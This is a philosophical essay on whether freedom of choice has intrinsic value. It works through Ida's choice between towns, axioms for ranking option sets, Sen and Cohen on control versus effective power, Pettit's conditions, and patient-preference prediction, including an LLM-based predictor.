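Most people would probably feel that Jill loses something in the second life, but the feeling may not be good evidence that she does. Nobody has ever had a guarantee like hers, and people who promise one are usually mistaken or have something to gain. We have learnt to be suspicious when someone closes off our options, and we may stay suspicious in an imaginary case where we have no reason to be. Similarly, a person who grew up poor may hate spending money even when she has everything she needs.

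This explanation is less convincing once nothing remains uncertain. Suppose the man who fasted at home, not knowing that thieves had emptied his pantry, died peacefully that night. He wanted to fast, never changed his mind, and can't need the food tomorrow. If we still think he failed to do what he believed he was doing, worry about the future can't be the reason.

Someone who cares only about results can answer that the man wanted to make a sacrifice and didn't make one, so he got a different result. That seems fair, but it counts as a result something he could achieve only if he had an alternative, which is what Sen's refined functioning describes. The disagreement is then about how many of the things people care about depend on having an alternative in this way. Jill probably didn't become an engineer in order to turn down teaching, though she may want to have had the option to teach.

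## Comparing a better single option with a wider choice

Jill may want to have had the option to teach even though she would have become an engineer either way. If that option adds something to her life, we can ask how much, and whether it could make up for a worse job.

Suppose Ida is about to move to one of two towns. In Northport she could work as a nurse, a gardener or a toll collector. In Southfield the only job open to her is teaching. Leaving aside any value in having chosen it, let her life be worth 10 as a nurse, 8 as a gardener, 3 as a toll collector and 12 as a teacher. She knows her tastes and they won't change, so in Northport she would be a nurse. Someone who cares only about results would send her to Southfield. Anyone who thinks choice has value of its own has to weigh having gardening and toll collecting as options she would turn down against the 2 points she would lose by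 moving to Northport.

### Counting the options

In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, the economists Pattanaik and Xu (1990) proposed three axioms, or basic conditions, for ranking option sets by how much freedom of choice they offer. *S* ≽ *T* means that *S* offers at least as much freedom as *T*, *S* ≻ *T* means that it offers more, and *S* ~ *T* means that they offer the same.

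| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No choice | Any two sets with one option each offer the same freedom | {*x*} ~ {*y*} |
| Expansion | Two options offer more freedom than one of them alone | {*x*, *y*} ≻ {*x*} |
| Independence | Adding the same new option to two sets, or removing it again, doesn't change how they rank | *A* ≽ *B* if and only if *A* ∪ {*z*} ≽ *B* ∪ {*z*}, where *z* is in neither *A* nor *B* |

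Each axiom looks reasonable. For example, someone who has to be a nurse and someone who has to be a teacher both have no choice of occupation, so it seems fair to call them equally free in this respect. But if the ranking is also transitive, meaning that *S* ≽ *T* and *T* ≽ *U* together imply *S* ≽ *U*, the axioms allow only a ranking by number of options.

The proof starts with sets of the same size. The no-choice axiom gives {nurse} ~ {teacher}. If we add gardening to both, independence gives {nurse, gardener} ~ {teacher, gardener}. Swapping one option for another therefore never changes how much freedom a set offers. Since we can turn any set into any other set of the same size by swapping options one at a time, all sets of the same size offer equal freedom.

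Larger sets also rank above smaller ones. The expansion axiom gives {nurse, gardener} ≻ {nurse}, and adding toll collecting to both gives {nurse, gardener, toll collector} ≻ {nurse, toll collector}. In the same way, an extra option always adds freedom. A set of five options ranks above a set of three because any three of the five tie with the smaller set, and all five rank above those three.

Pattanaik and Xu themselves call counting a "naive principle". According to *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025), they also noticed that it goes wrong with near-duplicates. In their example, a traveller who can use a blue car gets the option of a red one. By counting, this adds as much to her freedom as the option of taking a train would. The no-choice axiom gives {red car} ~ {train}, and the independence axiom then implies {blue car, red car} ~ {blue car, train}. The independence axiom is at fault,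 because how much an option adds depends on what is already in the set, and a red car adds much less to a blue car than a train does.

### Good options and bad ones

Counting options also doesn't reflect how good they are. Sen compares a set of three options that are great, terrific and wonderful with a set of three that are bad, awful and dismal. The two sets tie because each has three members. His objection is just as strong if each set has only one member. A set with only the wonderful option seems better than a set with only the dismal one, but the no-choice axiom ranks them equally.

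Foster shows that the theorem depends mainly on the no-choice axiom by weakening the other two. He first lets an extra option leave freedom unchanged, as long as it never reduces it. Only two rankings then satisfy the axioms: one that counts options and one that treats all sets as equal. He then keeps only half of the independence axiom, so that adding the same option to two sets preserves their ranking but removing a shared option may change it. This allows rankings that count options up to some limit and ignore any beyond it. If the limit is five, a sixth pension plan adds no freedom. That is more sensible than counting every option, but up to the limit a terrible plan still counts as much as an excellent one.

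Gustafsson defends the idea behind the no-choice axiom. He accepts that being forced into a good outcome may be better than being forced into a bad one, but argues that the difference can't come from more freedom of choice, because neither person has any. This is a good reply if we want to rank freedom alone. But Sen thinks that how much freedom a person has depends partly on how good her options are. And Ida wants to know which town is better for her overall, which depends on the quality of the jobs however we define freedom.

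### Adding a weight for each further option

One way to include quality is to add up the values of all the options. Northport then gets 10 + 8 + 3 = 21 and Southfield gets 12. But Ida can have only one job, and on this method a town with two jobs worth 7 each would also beat Southfield.

It makes more sense to start with the best option and add something for the others. Let *n* be the number of options in *S*, and *w* the value of having each option beyond the first. Then *V*(*S*) = max *v*(*x*) + *w*(*n* − 1), where the maximum is over the options in *S*. With a single option, the second term is zero, since she has no choice. If *w* is 0, this is elementary evaluation, which values a set by its best option.

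If each further job is worth *w* points, Northport is worth 10 + 2*w* and Southfield is worth 12, so they tie when *w* = 1. Southfield is better by 12 to 11 if *w* is 0.5, and Northport is better by 13 to 12 if *w* is 1.5.

Now suppose a second hospital opens in Northport, across the street from the first, and Ida could do the same nursing job there. This job is also worth 10.

| | Northport | Northport with the second nursing job | Southfield |
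| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of options | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Value of the best option | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| Best option plus *w* for each further one | 10 + 2*w* | 10 + 3*w* | 12 |

The towns now tie at *w* = ⅔. If *w* is 0.8, Southfield used to score higher, 12 to 11.6, but Northport now scores higher, 12.4 to 12, even though Ida has gained almost nothing. A smaller *w* only raises the number of copies needed. If *w* is 0.05, 39 copies of the nursing job are enough to make Northport the better town.

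Foster also describes rules that Walter Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu studied in 1993, which need no weight. One rule ranks sets by their best options and uses the number of options only to break ties. Under this rule, the person in Sen's example who goes on living in way A is worse off without B, C and D, but no number of extra jobs could make up for a slightly worse best job. Another rule ranks sets by the number of options first, so Northport ranks higher even if teaching is worth a thousand. Neither rule is plausible as an account of what Ida should care about.

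Foster's own method combines quality and number without assigning values to the jobs. We count how many of all the jobs under consideration a town's best job beats or equals, and then take, for example, the average of this count and the number of jobs the town offers. If there are only four jobs in the world, teaching beats or equals four and nursing three, so Southfield gets (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5 and Northport gets (3 + 3)/2 = 3. But suppose there are five more jobs, all better than nursing and worse than teaching, which neither town offers. Southfield now gets (9 + 1)/2 = 5 and Northport still gets 3, so the ranking has reversed because of jobs that Ida can't have in either town. It seems better to admit that we need to know how much better teaching is than nursing.

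Adding *w* for each further option can also reverse the ranking of two towns when both gain the same option. Suppose *w* is 0.5, so Southfield leads by 12 to 11, and then an employer offers Ida a job worth 15 in either town. Southfield is now worth 15.5 and Northport 16.5. Foster thinks it is fundamental to freedom that adding the same option to two sets can't reverse their ranking. But the reversal seems right as a judgement about which town is better for Ida. She would take the new job in either town, so the advantage of teaching over nursing no longer matters, and the only remaining difference is that Northport gives her more choice.

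### Options that a reasonable person might pick

Toll collecting probably shouldn't count for as much as gardening. Puppe and Xu, in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, call an option *essential* in a set if removing it would leave the person with less freedom. One way to identify the essential options is to include every option that comes top of the set on at least one preference ordering a reasonable person might have. If nobody reasonable would collect tolls when she could garden or nurse, only two of the jobs in Northport are essential. If we give weight only to these, Northport is worth 10 + *w*, and it ties with Southfield at *w* = 2 instead of 1.

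Puppe and Xu compare two sets without using a weight. They put all the options together, find the essential ones, and see which set has more of them. If reasonable people disagree about whether nursing, gardening or teaching is best, all three are essential, and Northport ranks higher because it has two of them and Southfield has one. If everyone reasonable would prefer teaching, it is the only essential option, and Southfield ranks higher because Northport doesn't have it.

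This rule can produce a circular ranking. Suppose one landlord offers three flats, one bright, one quiet and one cheap. A second offers a cottage by the sea and a farmhouse. A third offers a single flat that is brighter, quieter and cheaper than any of the first landlord's, though some people would still prefer the cottage or the farmhouse. If reasonable tastes differ in the right ways, the three flats beat the two houses by three to two, and the two houses beat the excellent flat by two to one. But the excellent flat beats the three flats by one to nil, because nobody would pick any of them when it is available. Puppe and Xu show that their rule gives a transitive ranking only in very restrictive circumstances, and take this to suggest that a good ranking needs more information.

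Foster avoids the circle by leaving some pairs of sets unranked. He ranks one set above another if its best option is at least as good on every preference in the list and better on at least one. In his example, Kamala loves Bollywood films. On some nights she wants dancing and no fights, and on others she wants fights and no dancing. A cinema that shows the film with the most dancing and the film with the most fighting gives her more freedom than one that shows two films in between, because on any night the first cinema has something she likes better. This holds even though her preference between any two of the films reverses with her mood.

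He extends this to a ranking of all sets by counting the options that a set *effectively* contains. An option is effectively in a set if, on every preference in the list, the set has something at least as good. With only one preference in the list, this ranks sets by their best option. If the list includes every logically possible preference, nothing makes up for a missing option, and the ranking is the same as Pattanaik and Xu's counting. So on this approach, how much the unchosen options matter depends on which preferences we include.

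If the list contains Ida's own possible future tastes, the extra jobs could have only the instrumental value that Kreps described, and they have none because her tastes are fixed. If the list contains the preferences of reasonable people in general, the gardening job counts even though she will never want it. But it isn't obvious why it should matter to Ida that someone else might reasonably want to be a gardener. The best answer is probably that an option with some merit gives her a real decision to make, and turning it down is part of how she directs her life. This is a reason to count gardening and leave out toll collecting, but it comes from the view that a good life must be self-directed, not from the ranking.

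Counting only essential options also does little to exclude near-duplicates. A red car and a blue car both count as essential, because some reasonable people prefer red and others prefer blue.

### Measuring diversity

Pattanaik and Xu returned to the problem in 2000 with a measure of how similar two options are that doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. With it we could sort the options into groups of similar ones and count the groups. Ida's two nursing jobs would form one group, so Northport would still be worth 10 + 2*w* after the second hospital opened. But similarity comes in degrees, so somebody has to decide where one group stops and the next begins. In a row that runs from hospital nurse to school nurse to teaching assistant to teacher, each job may be much like the next, while the two at the ends are quite different.

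Fayard, Pirlot and Tsoukiàs (2025), in *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective value*, score a set of options without sorting the options into groups. They point out that someone with ten ways of walking to work has more options than someone who can walk or cycle, but less variety. Their measure treats a life as a point whose coordinates are levels of different functionings, such as health and company. If a person can have 10 of health and 3 of company, the measure includes the whole rectangle of points with at most 10 of health and at most 3 of company. Other lives open to her add to this region if they offer more of either. Each point *a* in the region has a value *v*(*a*), and a function φ determines how much that value counts. The set's score is the total over the region, ∫ φ(*v*(*a*)) d*a*.

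A near-copy of an existing option adds only a thin strip to the region. Suppose a life's value is the sum of its two coordinates and φ leaves values as they are. The set that contains only (10, 3) then scores 195. Adding a life at (9.9, 3.1) raises the score to about 203, whereas counting options would double the score.

Fayard and colleagues use the same values to compare three sets. The first holds a single life, at (10, 3), worth 13. The second holds eight lives, from (1, 8) to (8, 1), worth 9 each. The third holds two lives, at (2, 10) and (5, 5), worth 12 and 10. They score the sets with three versions of φ. Squaring a value gives the best lives more influence, and taking its square root gives them less. The scores are comparable only within a row.

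| How much a value *v* counts | One life worth 13 | Eight lives worth 9 each | Two lives worth 12 and 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| √*v* | 74.0 | 83.95 | 83.55 |
| *v* | 195 | 204 | 210 |
| *v*² | 1,540 | 1,302 | 1,475.8 |

Each set ranks first once. Fayard and colleagues leave finding a particular person's φ to future work, so their measure has the same gap as the formula with *w*.

They also assume that an option adds nothing if another is at least as good in every respect. This seems right for their example of going to work on one leg when one could walk, but it is less convincing for the religious man who fasts. If we record only nourishment as a functioning, eating is better than not eating, so by this measure he would lose nothing if someone forced him to eat. We could capture his loss only by also recording religious observance as a functioning.

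### Rankings that break down

Some people want to give choice intrinsic value without saying how much. They might rank one set above another whenever it contains the other and more, and otherwise compare sets by how much the person likes the best option in each. Suppose Northport now offers Ida nursing and gardening, a nearby village offers only nursing, and an island offers only pharmacy, which she likes exactly as much as nursing. Northport beats the village because it offers nursing and more. Northport ties with the island because their best jobs are equally good and neither set contains the other. The island ties with the village for the same reason. But if Northport is as good as the island, and the island is as good as the village, Northport can't be better than the village.

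In *Ranking Opportunity Sets on the Basis of their Freedom of Choice* (1998), the economist Nicolas Gravel proved a general result of this kind, which he had circulated in 1994. He studied Sen's suggestion that preferences should supplement freedom of choice in ranking option sets. Such a ranking is transitive only if the person's preferences already favour whichever set offers more freedom. In that case, Gravel concludes, freedom has only instrumental value in the ranking. The problem affects ties; strict judgements that one set is better than another remain transitive without any further assumption.

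The formula with *w* does give a transitive ranking in Ida's case, because it gives every set a number. Northport is worth 10 + *w*, and the village and the island are worth 10 each. The formula avoids the difficulty because her preferences between jobs no longer settle how Northport compares with the island. So a person who thinks choice matters in itself can't apply that belief only when one set contains another. She also has to decide how much choice counts when she compares quite different sets.

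Gustafsson argues, more ambitiously, that freedom of choice has no intrinsic value at all. He states five conditions that he thinks would hold if it did, and argues that they can't all be true. They conflict when, for example, some rational people would buy an insurance policy and others would skip it, but all rational people would most like to get it free. Being able to buy or skip the policy is then more valuable freedom than having to buy it. Adding the option of getting it free can't make that freedom less valuable. But someone who can get the policy free gains no valuable freedom from also being able to buy or skip it, so having to take the free policy must be just as valuable as having all three options. It follows that having to take the free policy is more valuable freedom than having to buy it. But neither situation offers any choice, so neither can give more valuable freedom than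 the other.

Saying that clearly worse options add a little freedom doesn't avoid the contradiction, because buying and skipping would have to add as much freedom to the free policy as a real choice between them is worth. We could instead accept that an extra option can make freedom less valuable. Once the free policy arrives, the person has nothing left to think about, so she may have a better outcome but a less valuable choice. Gustafsson finds this implausible, since the person still has all her old options. It also implies that gaining an option she prefers can make her worse off. Suppose buying is worth 10, skipping is worth 9, and each further essential option adds *w* = 1. Her two options are then worth 11 in total. If a policy worth 10.5 appears and every rational person would take it, it becomes the only essential option, and her total falls to 10.5.

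An easier reply for Sen is to deny that all single options offer equal freedom. A person's freedom can then increase just because her only option has improved, so we can no longer treat the value of her freedom as the value of having a choice. This is a real concession, but Sen never claimed that we could measure freedom without looking at how good the options are.

### Who sets the weight

Since the original towns tie at *w* = 1, we could ask Ida whether she would be equally glad to move to either. If so, each further job is worth 1 to her. Her answer is reliable only if she believes that her tastes won't change, because otherwise she may want the extra jobs as a precaution. The question also assumes that she can say how much better one job is than another. If she can only rank the four jobs, neither the gap of 2 between teaching and nursing nor a *w* of 1 has any meaning.

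Giving every option the same weight is too simple. The first alternative to nursing may matter a great deal, because it gives Ida some say over her occupation, while the fiftieth hardly matters. Raz's idea of an adequate range suggests that the value of having options rises steeply with the first few good alternatives and then levels off, rather like Foster's counting up to a limit. The weight should also differ between areas of life, since a second possible career is worth more than a second breakfast cereal.

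People will still disagree about the weights. *Freedom counts* (2025), a survey of 4,902 people in ten countries, found that a large majority ranked sets by size when they judged how much freedom the sets offered, but that the rules they followed varied considerably. A government that compares two towns can't apply a different weight for each resident. It could follow Scanlon and use a standard weight, based on how important it generally is for people to make that kind of choice. For a decision about Ida's own life, there is more reason to use her own weight. Wall might say that she has set it too low, because he thinks autonomy benefits people whether or not they care about it.

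### Comparisons without an answer

Sen doesn't think we have to settle on a weight, because he accepts that some sets can't be ranked against each other. In 1991 he proposed that *S* ranks at least as high as *T* if we can match every option in *T* with a different option in *S* that is at least as good. Northport has no job as good as teaching, and Southfield has only one job to match against Northport's three, so neither town ranks above the other. Foster estimates that when a person strictly ranks five options from best to worst, Sen's rule leaves about 15% of comparisons between sets of those options unanswered. A rule that requires only a best option that is at least as good and at least as many options leaves about 10% unanswered.

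Disagreement about *w* can also leave some options unranked. If reasonable people put *w* between 0.2 and 0.8, they all agree that Southfield is better than Northport. If they put it between 0.5 and 1.5, they disagree, and we might conclude that neither town is better. But suppose a third town, Eastham, offers Ida the teaching job and also shop work worth 4. Eastham is worth 12 + *w*, which is more than Southfield for any positive *w* and more than Northport for any *w* below 2. People in this second range can all agree that Eastham is best without agreeing on a weight, just as people who weigh literacy and health differently can agree on some comparisons.

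The economist Kenneth Arrow objected in 1995 that if freedom is to have any operational meaning, "it must lead to a complete ordering." A minister who has money for only one town must pick one. But a ranking may be complete because it relies on something arbitrary, such as counting two nursing jobs across the street from each other as two options. Ida also has to move somewhere, but if neither Northport nor Southfield is better, she can go to either without making a mistake, and a friend who would have chosen the other has no reason to correct her.

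## Whether getting what one would have chosen is enough

Ida could also let her friend decide. If he picks Northport and she would have picked it too, she ends up in the same town with the same jobs open to her, but she hasn't chosen the town. In his Dewey Lectures, Sen distinguishes two parts of freedom. A person has *control* over a result if she makes the choice that brings it about. She has *effective power* over it if the result matches what she would choose, whoever brings it about. If Ida can rely on her friend to choose as she would have, she has effective power over where she lives, but no control.

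### Power without control

An unconscious patient's doctors think a certain treatment would improve her chances of recovery, but they know she would refuse it, so they don't give it. She has no control over the decision, yet Sen thinks the doctors have served her liberty. In a 1983 article, he concludes that "to see liberty exclusively in terms of who is exercising control is inadequate."

Sen's view of liberty comes partly from his work in social choice theory, which studies rules for turning many people's preferences into one decision. In 1970 he proved that no such rule can always give a consistent ranking while meeting three conditions. The rule must work whatever people prefer, follow any preference everyone shares, and let at least two people each settle some matter in their own personal lives, such as which book to read. Later writers asked whether settling a matter means that a person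 makes the choice herself, or that what she would have chosen determines the result even if she has no chance to choose. The proof works on either meaning, but as an account of liberty Sen prefers the broader one, which includes what she would have chosen. According to Queen's University in Canada, where he lectured on liberty in 1981–82, he rejected dividing liberty into pieces of individual control because that leaves out what people would have chosen.

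In *Inequality Reexamined*, Sen argues that getting what one would have chosen can make a person freer, even when others bring it about. He thinks it is often impossible to give each person "all the levers of control over her own life". His main example is public health. No villager can rid a region of malaria by herself. If health workers drain the marshes, the villagers get something that none of them chose, but Sen counts this as a gain in their freedom because they would choose to live without malaria if they could. In his view, a man who doesn't want to be mugged is also freer because the police patrol his street, although they decide where to patrol.

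This reasoning is most convincing where hardly anyone would choose differently, as with living longer or having enough to eat. In *Food and Freedom*, a lecture on food policy, Sen (1987) describes freedom from hunger as a matter of what a person is able to do, which public distribution of food can increase. Public distribution can also increase people's control. People who struggle to find enough to eat may have to do things they resent, so a labourer who can count on cheap rations finds it easier to leave a bad employer.

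### Cohen's objection

Cohen agrees that the villagers are better off without malaria, but in a chapter of *The Quality of Life* (1993) he denies that this makes them freer. Goods can do more for people than give them abilities. Milk nourishes a baby who can't choose whether to drink it, and a nutrient drip nourishes a sleeping patient. Neither exercises any freedom, but both gain something besides pleasure. Cohen uses the term *midfare* for the states that goods produce in a person, which in turn determine her utility. Midfare includes what a person is able to do, what she achieves by her own activity, and what she receives without taking part.

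Cohen thinks Sen's argument against measuring advantage by goods or by utility establishes only that midfare matters. The man with a parasite is undernourished on a diet that would be enough for someone else. This shows that we should look at his nourishment and not just at his food, but not that we should look at his *freedom* to be nourished. Cohen says the argument seems to support looking at freedom only because Sen uses "capability" both for all of midfare and for the part of it that involves freedom.

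Sen replied in the same volume that he had never meant that active effort was essential, and that other people's choices can greatly help a person to live as she would like. Cohen returned to the question in *Amartya Sen's Unequal World* (1994), a review of *Inequality Reexamined*. Begon quotes his distinction between two values in the successful exercise of freedom, that the world conforms to a person's will and that she is the one who makes it conform. Cohen accepts that the second sometimes matters little. But if an unusually cold winter had killed the mosquitoes, the villagers would also have what they wanted, and it would be odd to say that they had gained more say over anything.

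This disagreement is partly about the word "freedom". The economist Frank Knight thought it a misuse of language to say that someone who can't afford something lacks the freedom to buy it, and preferred to say that he lacks the power. In *Freedom of Choice*, Sen answers that the label may not matter, as long as we give what it describes the importance it deserves. He adds that it may be unfair to define freedom narrowly while drawing on the appeal of the broader idea. Cohen could use this remark against him. Freedom appeals to people partly because they want to run their own lives, and the villagers have no more control over theirs after someone else drains a marsh.

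Begon gives a simpler account of what the villagers gain. She agrees with Cohen that freedom requires control, and that living where there is no malaria isn't a capability in itself. But a person who doesn't have malaria can work, travel and make plans, so a government that cares about capabilities has good reason to get rid of the disease. She also points out that people who live among mosquitoes have some control over their health if they have nets and drugs. Draining the marsh makes everyone healthier, as they would choose to be, while handing out nets gives each villager more say over whether she falls ill. Both could be called gains in freedom, so we couldn't decide between the policies by appealing to freedom alone.

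### Pettit's conditions

Philip Pettit (2001), in *Capability and Freedom*, argues that Cohen attacks a view Sen doesn't hold. Cohen assumes that capability requires people to choose actively, but Pettit thinks it requires only that their preferences be *decisive*, meaning that what happens depends on what they are disposed to choose. He accepts that simply getting what one wants isn't enough. A person has to get it because she prefers it, so getting the cold winter she wanted doesn't count.

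Someone else can act on a person's preference in several ways. He can follow her instructions, or guess what she wants, knowing that she will dismiss him if he often guesses wrong. She can also leave an arrangement alone and step in only if it stops suiting her, which Pettit calls virtual control. Suppose a woman's brother manages her flat while she lives abroad. She reads the accounts every month and has never had to object, but the flat stays as she likes it because she would object if it didn't. In a later chapter, *Freedom in the Spirit of Sen*, Pettit treats the difference between active and virtual control as independent of whether a person's freedom is direct or indirect.

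Pettit's first condition for a preference to be decisive is that it must be decisive whatever its content. A woman must get A if she prefers A, and B if she prefers B. Pettit takes his argument for this from Isaiah Berlin. If getting what he actually prefers were enough, a prisoner who wants to be out could make himself free by learning to like his cell. Pettit notes that Sen accepts the condition, since Sen thinks a person loses something when the options she didn't choose disappear.

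But the villagers don't seem to meet this condition. If one of them wanted the mosquitoes back, perhaps because he sells nets for a living, he wouldn't get them. If his neighbour, who is delighted that they are gone, changed her mind, she wouldn't get them back either. So neither has a decisive preference about malaria, even though both may have what they prefer.

Pettit's discussion of the police suggests an answer. The police prevent street crime because citizens want them to, and citizens would make them change if they stopped answering to what citizens want. Each citizen's preference has some influence because the others have the same kind of preference. Pettit says that such democratic institutions may give people something close to indirect freedom, though only at a modest level and in a collective form. This claim is reasonable, but much weaker than the claim that each villager has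 effective power over malaria. It also depends on how the marsh came to be drained. If a dictator drained it for his own reasons, the villagers would have the same health but no influence, so on Pettit's account they would not be freer in this respect.

### The kindly master

A dictator might do what his subjects want because he wants to please them. Pettit imagines an oil-rich ruler who decides, perhaps on a whim, to spend his income on the poor. He provides plenty of food, brings in excellent teachers, subsidizes helicopters for public use and flies seriously ill people to the best hospitals abroad. His subjects can choose whether to use any of this, including whether to be nourished and whether to study, so their preferences are decisive whatever their content.

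Pettit thinks they still lack capabilities, because their preferences are decisive only as long as one man is willing to let them be. So he adds a condition that he doesn't find explicitly in Sen, that a preference must be decisive without depending on anyone's favour. He defends it with a variation on the prisoner example. Suppose a servant has a bad temper and his master makes his life difficult. If favour didn't matter, the servant could make himself free by learning to flatter his master or to hide what he is doing.

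The following cases show how much each condition adds. Livia lives in someone else's household and wants to spend her evenings playing music.

| | She gets her music | She would get something else if she preferred it | She doesn't depend on anyone's favour | She decides herself |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Her master makes everyone play music | yes | no | no | no |
| Her kindly master arranges whatever she would choose | yes | yes | no | no |
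| A steward whom she can dismiss arranges whatever she would choose | yes | yes | yes | no |
| She arranges her own evenings | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Livia has effective power in the last three cases, if effective power means that the results would still match her preferences if those changed. Pettit thinks she is free only in the last two. Someone who thinks freedom requires active choice would say she is free only in the last one.

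Sen (2001), in *Symposium on Amartya Sen's philosophy*, replied to Pettit with an example about disabled people. One woman can leave her house whenever she likes because volunteers are always willing to help her. Another can because she has servants who must obey her. Sen says both have the capability to move about freely, and he wants to keep them distinct from a woman who has no help and can't go out. He can accept that the volunteers could stop coming, and that this matters, without agreeing that the woman they help is unable to go out. Qizilbash, in *Some Reflections on Capability and Republican Freedom*, thinks Sen's and Pettit's views are closer than this exchange suggests, and traces some of the connection to Marx.

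Begon sides with Pettit on public policy. She argues that people can't form and carry out plans if they can't be sure that help will continue, and that a government doesn't respect people as agents if it leaves them to court the goodwill of volunteers. This is a good reason for a government to entitle people to paid helpers, but it doesn't count against Sen's description, because a woman with willing volunteers can go out today, unlike a woman with no help.

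Her argument about planning makes the problem with volunteers a matter of risk. Robeyns suggests describing capabilities by their robustness, or how likely a person is to succeed if she tries to use them. She also cites Jonathan Wolff and Avner De-Shalit, who hold that the risk of losing a functioning makes a person's situation worse even if she never loses it. But Pettit's worry isn't quite about risk. Suppose the ruler is 99% certain to keep a clinic open next year, while patients in a neighbouring country have a legal right to a clinic, but money is short and it has only a 95% chance of staying open. The ruler's clinic is more robust, but Pettit would say that only the neighbours have the capability.

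Pettit makes his case more vivid by supposing that the subjects have to fawn on the ruler and his family to keep their benefits. This is bad for them because of the humiliation and the pretence, which someone who cares only about results can also count. But if the ruler will certainly never change his mind and doesn't care what anybody thinks of him, nobody needs to flatter him or worry about losing their benefits. The subjects still can't demand a clinic as their right. This seems to be a real complaint, but it concerns their standing towards the ruler, not how well they eat or how freely they plan. It fits more naturally with the view that people are owed choice than with Sen's claim that choice is part of well-being.

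Pettit argues that even if the main problem is dependence on others, people need more than a guarantee of good functionings with no option to refuse them. An agency that could stop people opting out could presumably also stop them opting in, so they would have to stay in its favour. This is plausible for a compulsory clinic with guards at the door, but less so for malaria, because once the mosquitoes have gone, nobody needs any power over the villagers to keep them healthy. Pettit's argument therefore gives people a reason to want a way out of arrangements that someone else runs, but not a reason to want every option they have lost.

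Hanna's predictor AI by definition does whatever she would have chosen, so it meets the condition about content. Who can alter the system determines whether she depends on anyone's favour. If the company that runs it may change it at will, the company is in much the same position as the ruler, however well the system works.

### Who decides what a person has reason to value

Sen values capabilities to achieve the functionings that people "have reason to value". The economist Robert Sugden objected to this phrase in a 2006 article that compares Sen with Mill. He argued that it lets others judge which of a person's desires are reasonable, and so could lead to restrictions on her choices. He thinks we should instead value the opportunity to get whatever we might desire, an idea he finds in Mill.

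His objection matters for effective power because it is easy to confuse what a person would have chosen with what she would have had reason to choose. Piotr has smoked since he was a boy. Someone who shops for him by predicting his choices will buy cigarettes. Someone who chooses what he has reason to value may buy nicotine patches, and may believe that Piotr would want them if he thought clearly. Even if that is true, this second shopper is acting as Piotr's guardian rather than predicting what he would choose.

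Sen can answer that the reasons have to be Piotr's own, so if Piotr has thought about smoking and wants to go on, the shopper should not buy him patches. This answer is harder to apply if Piotr hasn't thought about it, because the shopper then has to guess what he would conclude if he did, and nothing in Piotr's past will show that the guess is wrong. In such cases people tend to conclude that the other person would agree with them.

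Sugden's alternative avoids this problem as long as Piotr can do his own shopping, since he only needs a shop that sells both. It can't help with the unconscious patient, because doctors can't give her the opportunity to have whatever she might desire. They have to treat her or not, and they will have a particular reason for whichever they choose.

### Predicting what a patient would choose

If a patient can't decide and has left no instructions, doctors often ask a relative what she would have wanted, a practice called substituted judgement. In a 2006 review, David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler pooled studies that asked patients what treatment they would want in hypothetical situations, and asked the people who would decide for them to guess the answers. The guesses were right 68% of the time.

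One proposal is to let a computer predict the patient's choice from the known preferences of people who resemble her, for example in age and sex. Critics object that data about other people don't reflect her own values or reasons. In a 2024 article in the *American Journal of Bioethics*, Brian Earp and colleagues propose a "personalized patient preference predictor" to meet this objection. It would be a large language model further trained on material from the patient herself, such as her earlier treatment decisions. They argue that it is technically feasible and could be more accurate than the earlier kind of predictor, but the article doesn't report a trial.

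Pettit's conditions help explain why the source of the data matters. Suppose 80% of women in their late seventies would refuse a certain operation, and a computer therefore predicts that Greta, who is seventy-eight, would refuse it. The prediction is probably right. But the computer would have predicted the same if Greta had badly wanted the operation, because it used no information about her own wishes. If the doctors follow it, she may get what she prefers, but not because she prefers it. A predictor that uses her own letters and decisions does better, though only to the extent that her wishes influenced them. By the same standard, a daughter who guesses from what most old people want does no better than the computer.

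Patients may also care about who decides. Greta might want her husband to make the decision even if a machine is more likely to get it right, because she trusts him or because he will have to live with the result. Pettit allows for such preferences when he notes that a person may sometimes prefer that other people's wishes prevail. If Greta wants her husband to decide, doctors who follow an accurate prediction about the operation go against her preference about how to decide. They could try to predict that preference too, but it would be simpler to ask people while they are well.

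The objection that Greta didn't choose is weak here, because she can't choose, and neither a relative's guess nor a computer's would give her control. Prediction is harder to justify for someone like Hanna, whom the system could ask.

### When there may be no answer

Pettit assumes that what a person would have chosen expresses a disposition she actually has. If it didn't, acting on it wouldn't give her, as she actually is, any power. But Greta may never have thought about living on a ventilator, and her general attitudes may not determine whether she would have chosen to. She might have accepted a ventilator if a cheerful doctor had asked in the morning and refused it if a tired doctor had asked at night.

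Suppose a computer predicts a 60% chance that each of a hundred patients would accept a ventilator. This could mean that sixty have a settled wish to accept and forty a settled wish to refuse, but the prediction doesn't distinguish them. If doctors put all hundred on ventilators, they will follow the wishes of sixty. If they instead draw lots so that sixty get one, they will follow the wishes of only fifty-two on average, thirty-six who would accept and sixteen who would refuse. So they should treat everyone, unless treating someone who would refuse is much worse than failing to treat someone who would accept. Better data would help them identify the forty who would refuse.

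The same 60% could also mean that none of the hundred has a settled wish, and that each would accept on some occasions and refuse on others. Better data wouldn't help then, because there would be no settled wish to discover, and treating everyone wouldn't go against the wishes of forty people. The doctors would need another reason for their decision, such as that a patient can stop using a ventilator later but death is irreversible. Telling the family that she would have chosen this would be misleading.

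People often settle what they want only by making the decision. Consider Amira, whose surgeon advises her to have a damaged leg amputated. She spends two weeks talking to her sister, to a physiotherapist and to a man who runs marathons on a prosthetic leg, and then agrees. At the start she had no preference she could have reported. To predict her answer, a computer would have to predict whom she would meet, in what order, and what they would say. If she would have refused after meeting different people, it is hard to say which answer counts as the one she would have given.

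Making the decision herself may also affect what happens afterwards. Because Amira chose the operation, she has a reason to make it succeed, and she may work harder at learning to walk than she would if someone else had decided for her. She could come to accept someone else's decision, but she would then be adjusting to a result rather than carrying out her own plan. This difference wouldn't matter to an unconscious patient until she woke. It matters more for decisions about work, marriage or where to live, where much of what a person values comes from what she does after choosing.

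### Wishes that have adapted

Even a settled and predictable wish may be a poor guide to what a person would choose in better circumstances. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of people who are very sick but have adapted to it and sincerely say their health is fine. A system that learned from their choices could accurately predict that they won't go to a doctor.

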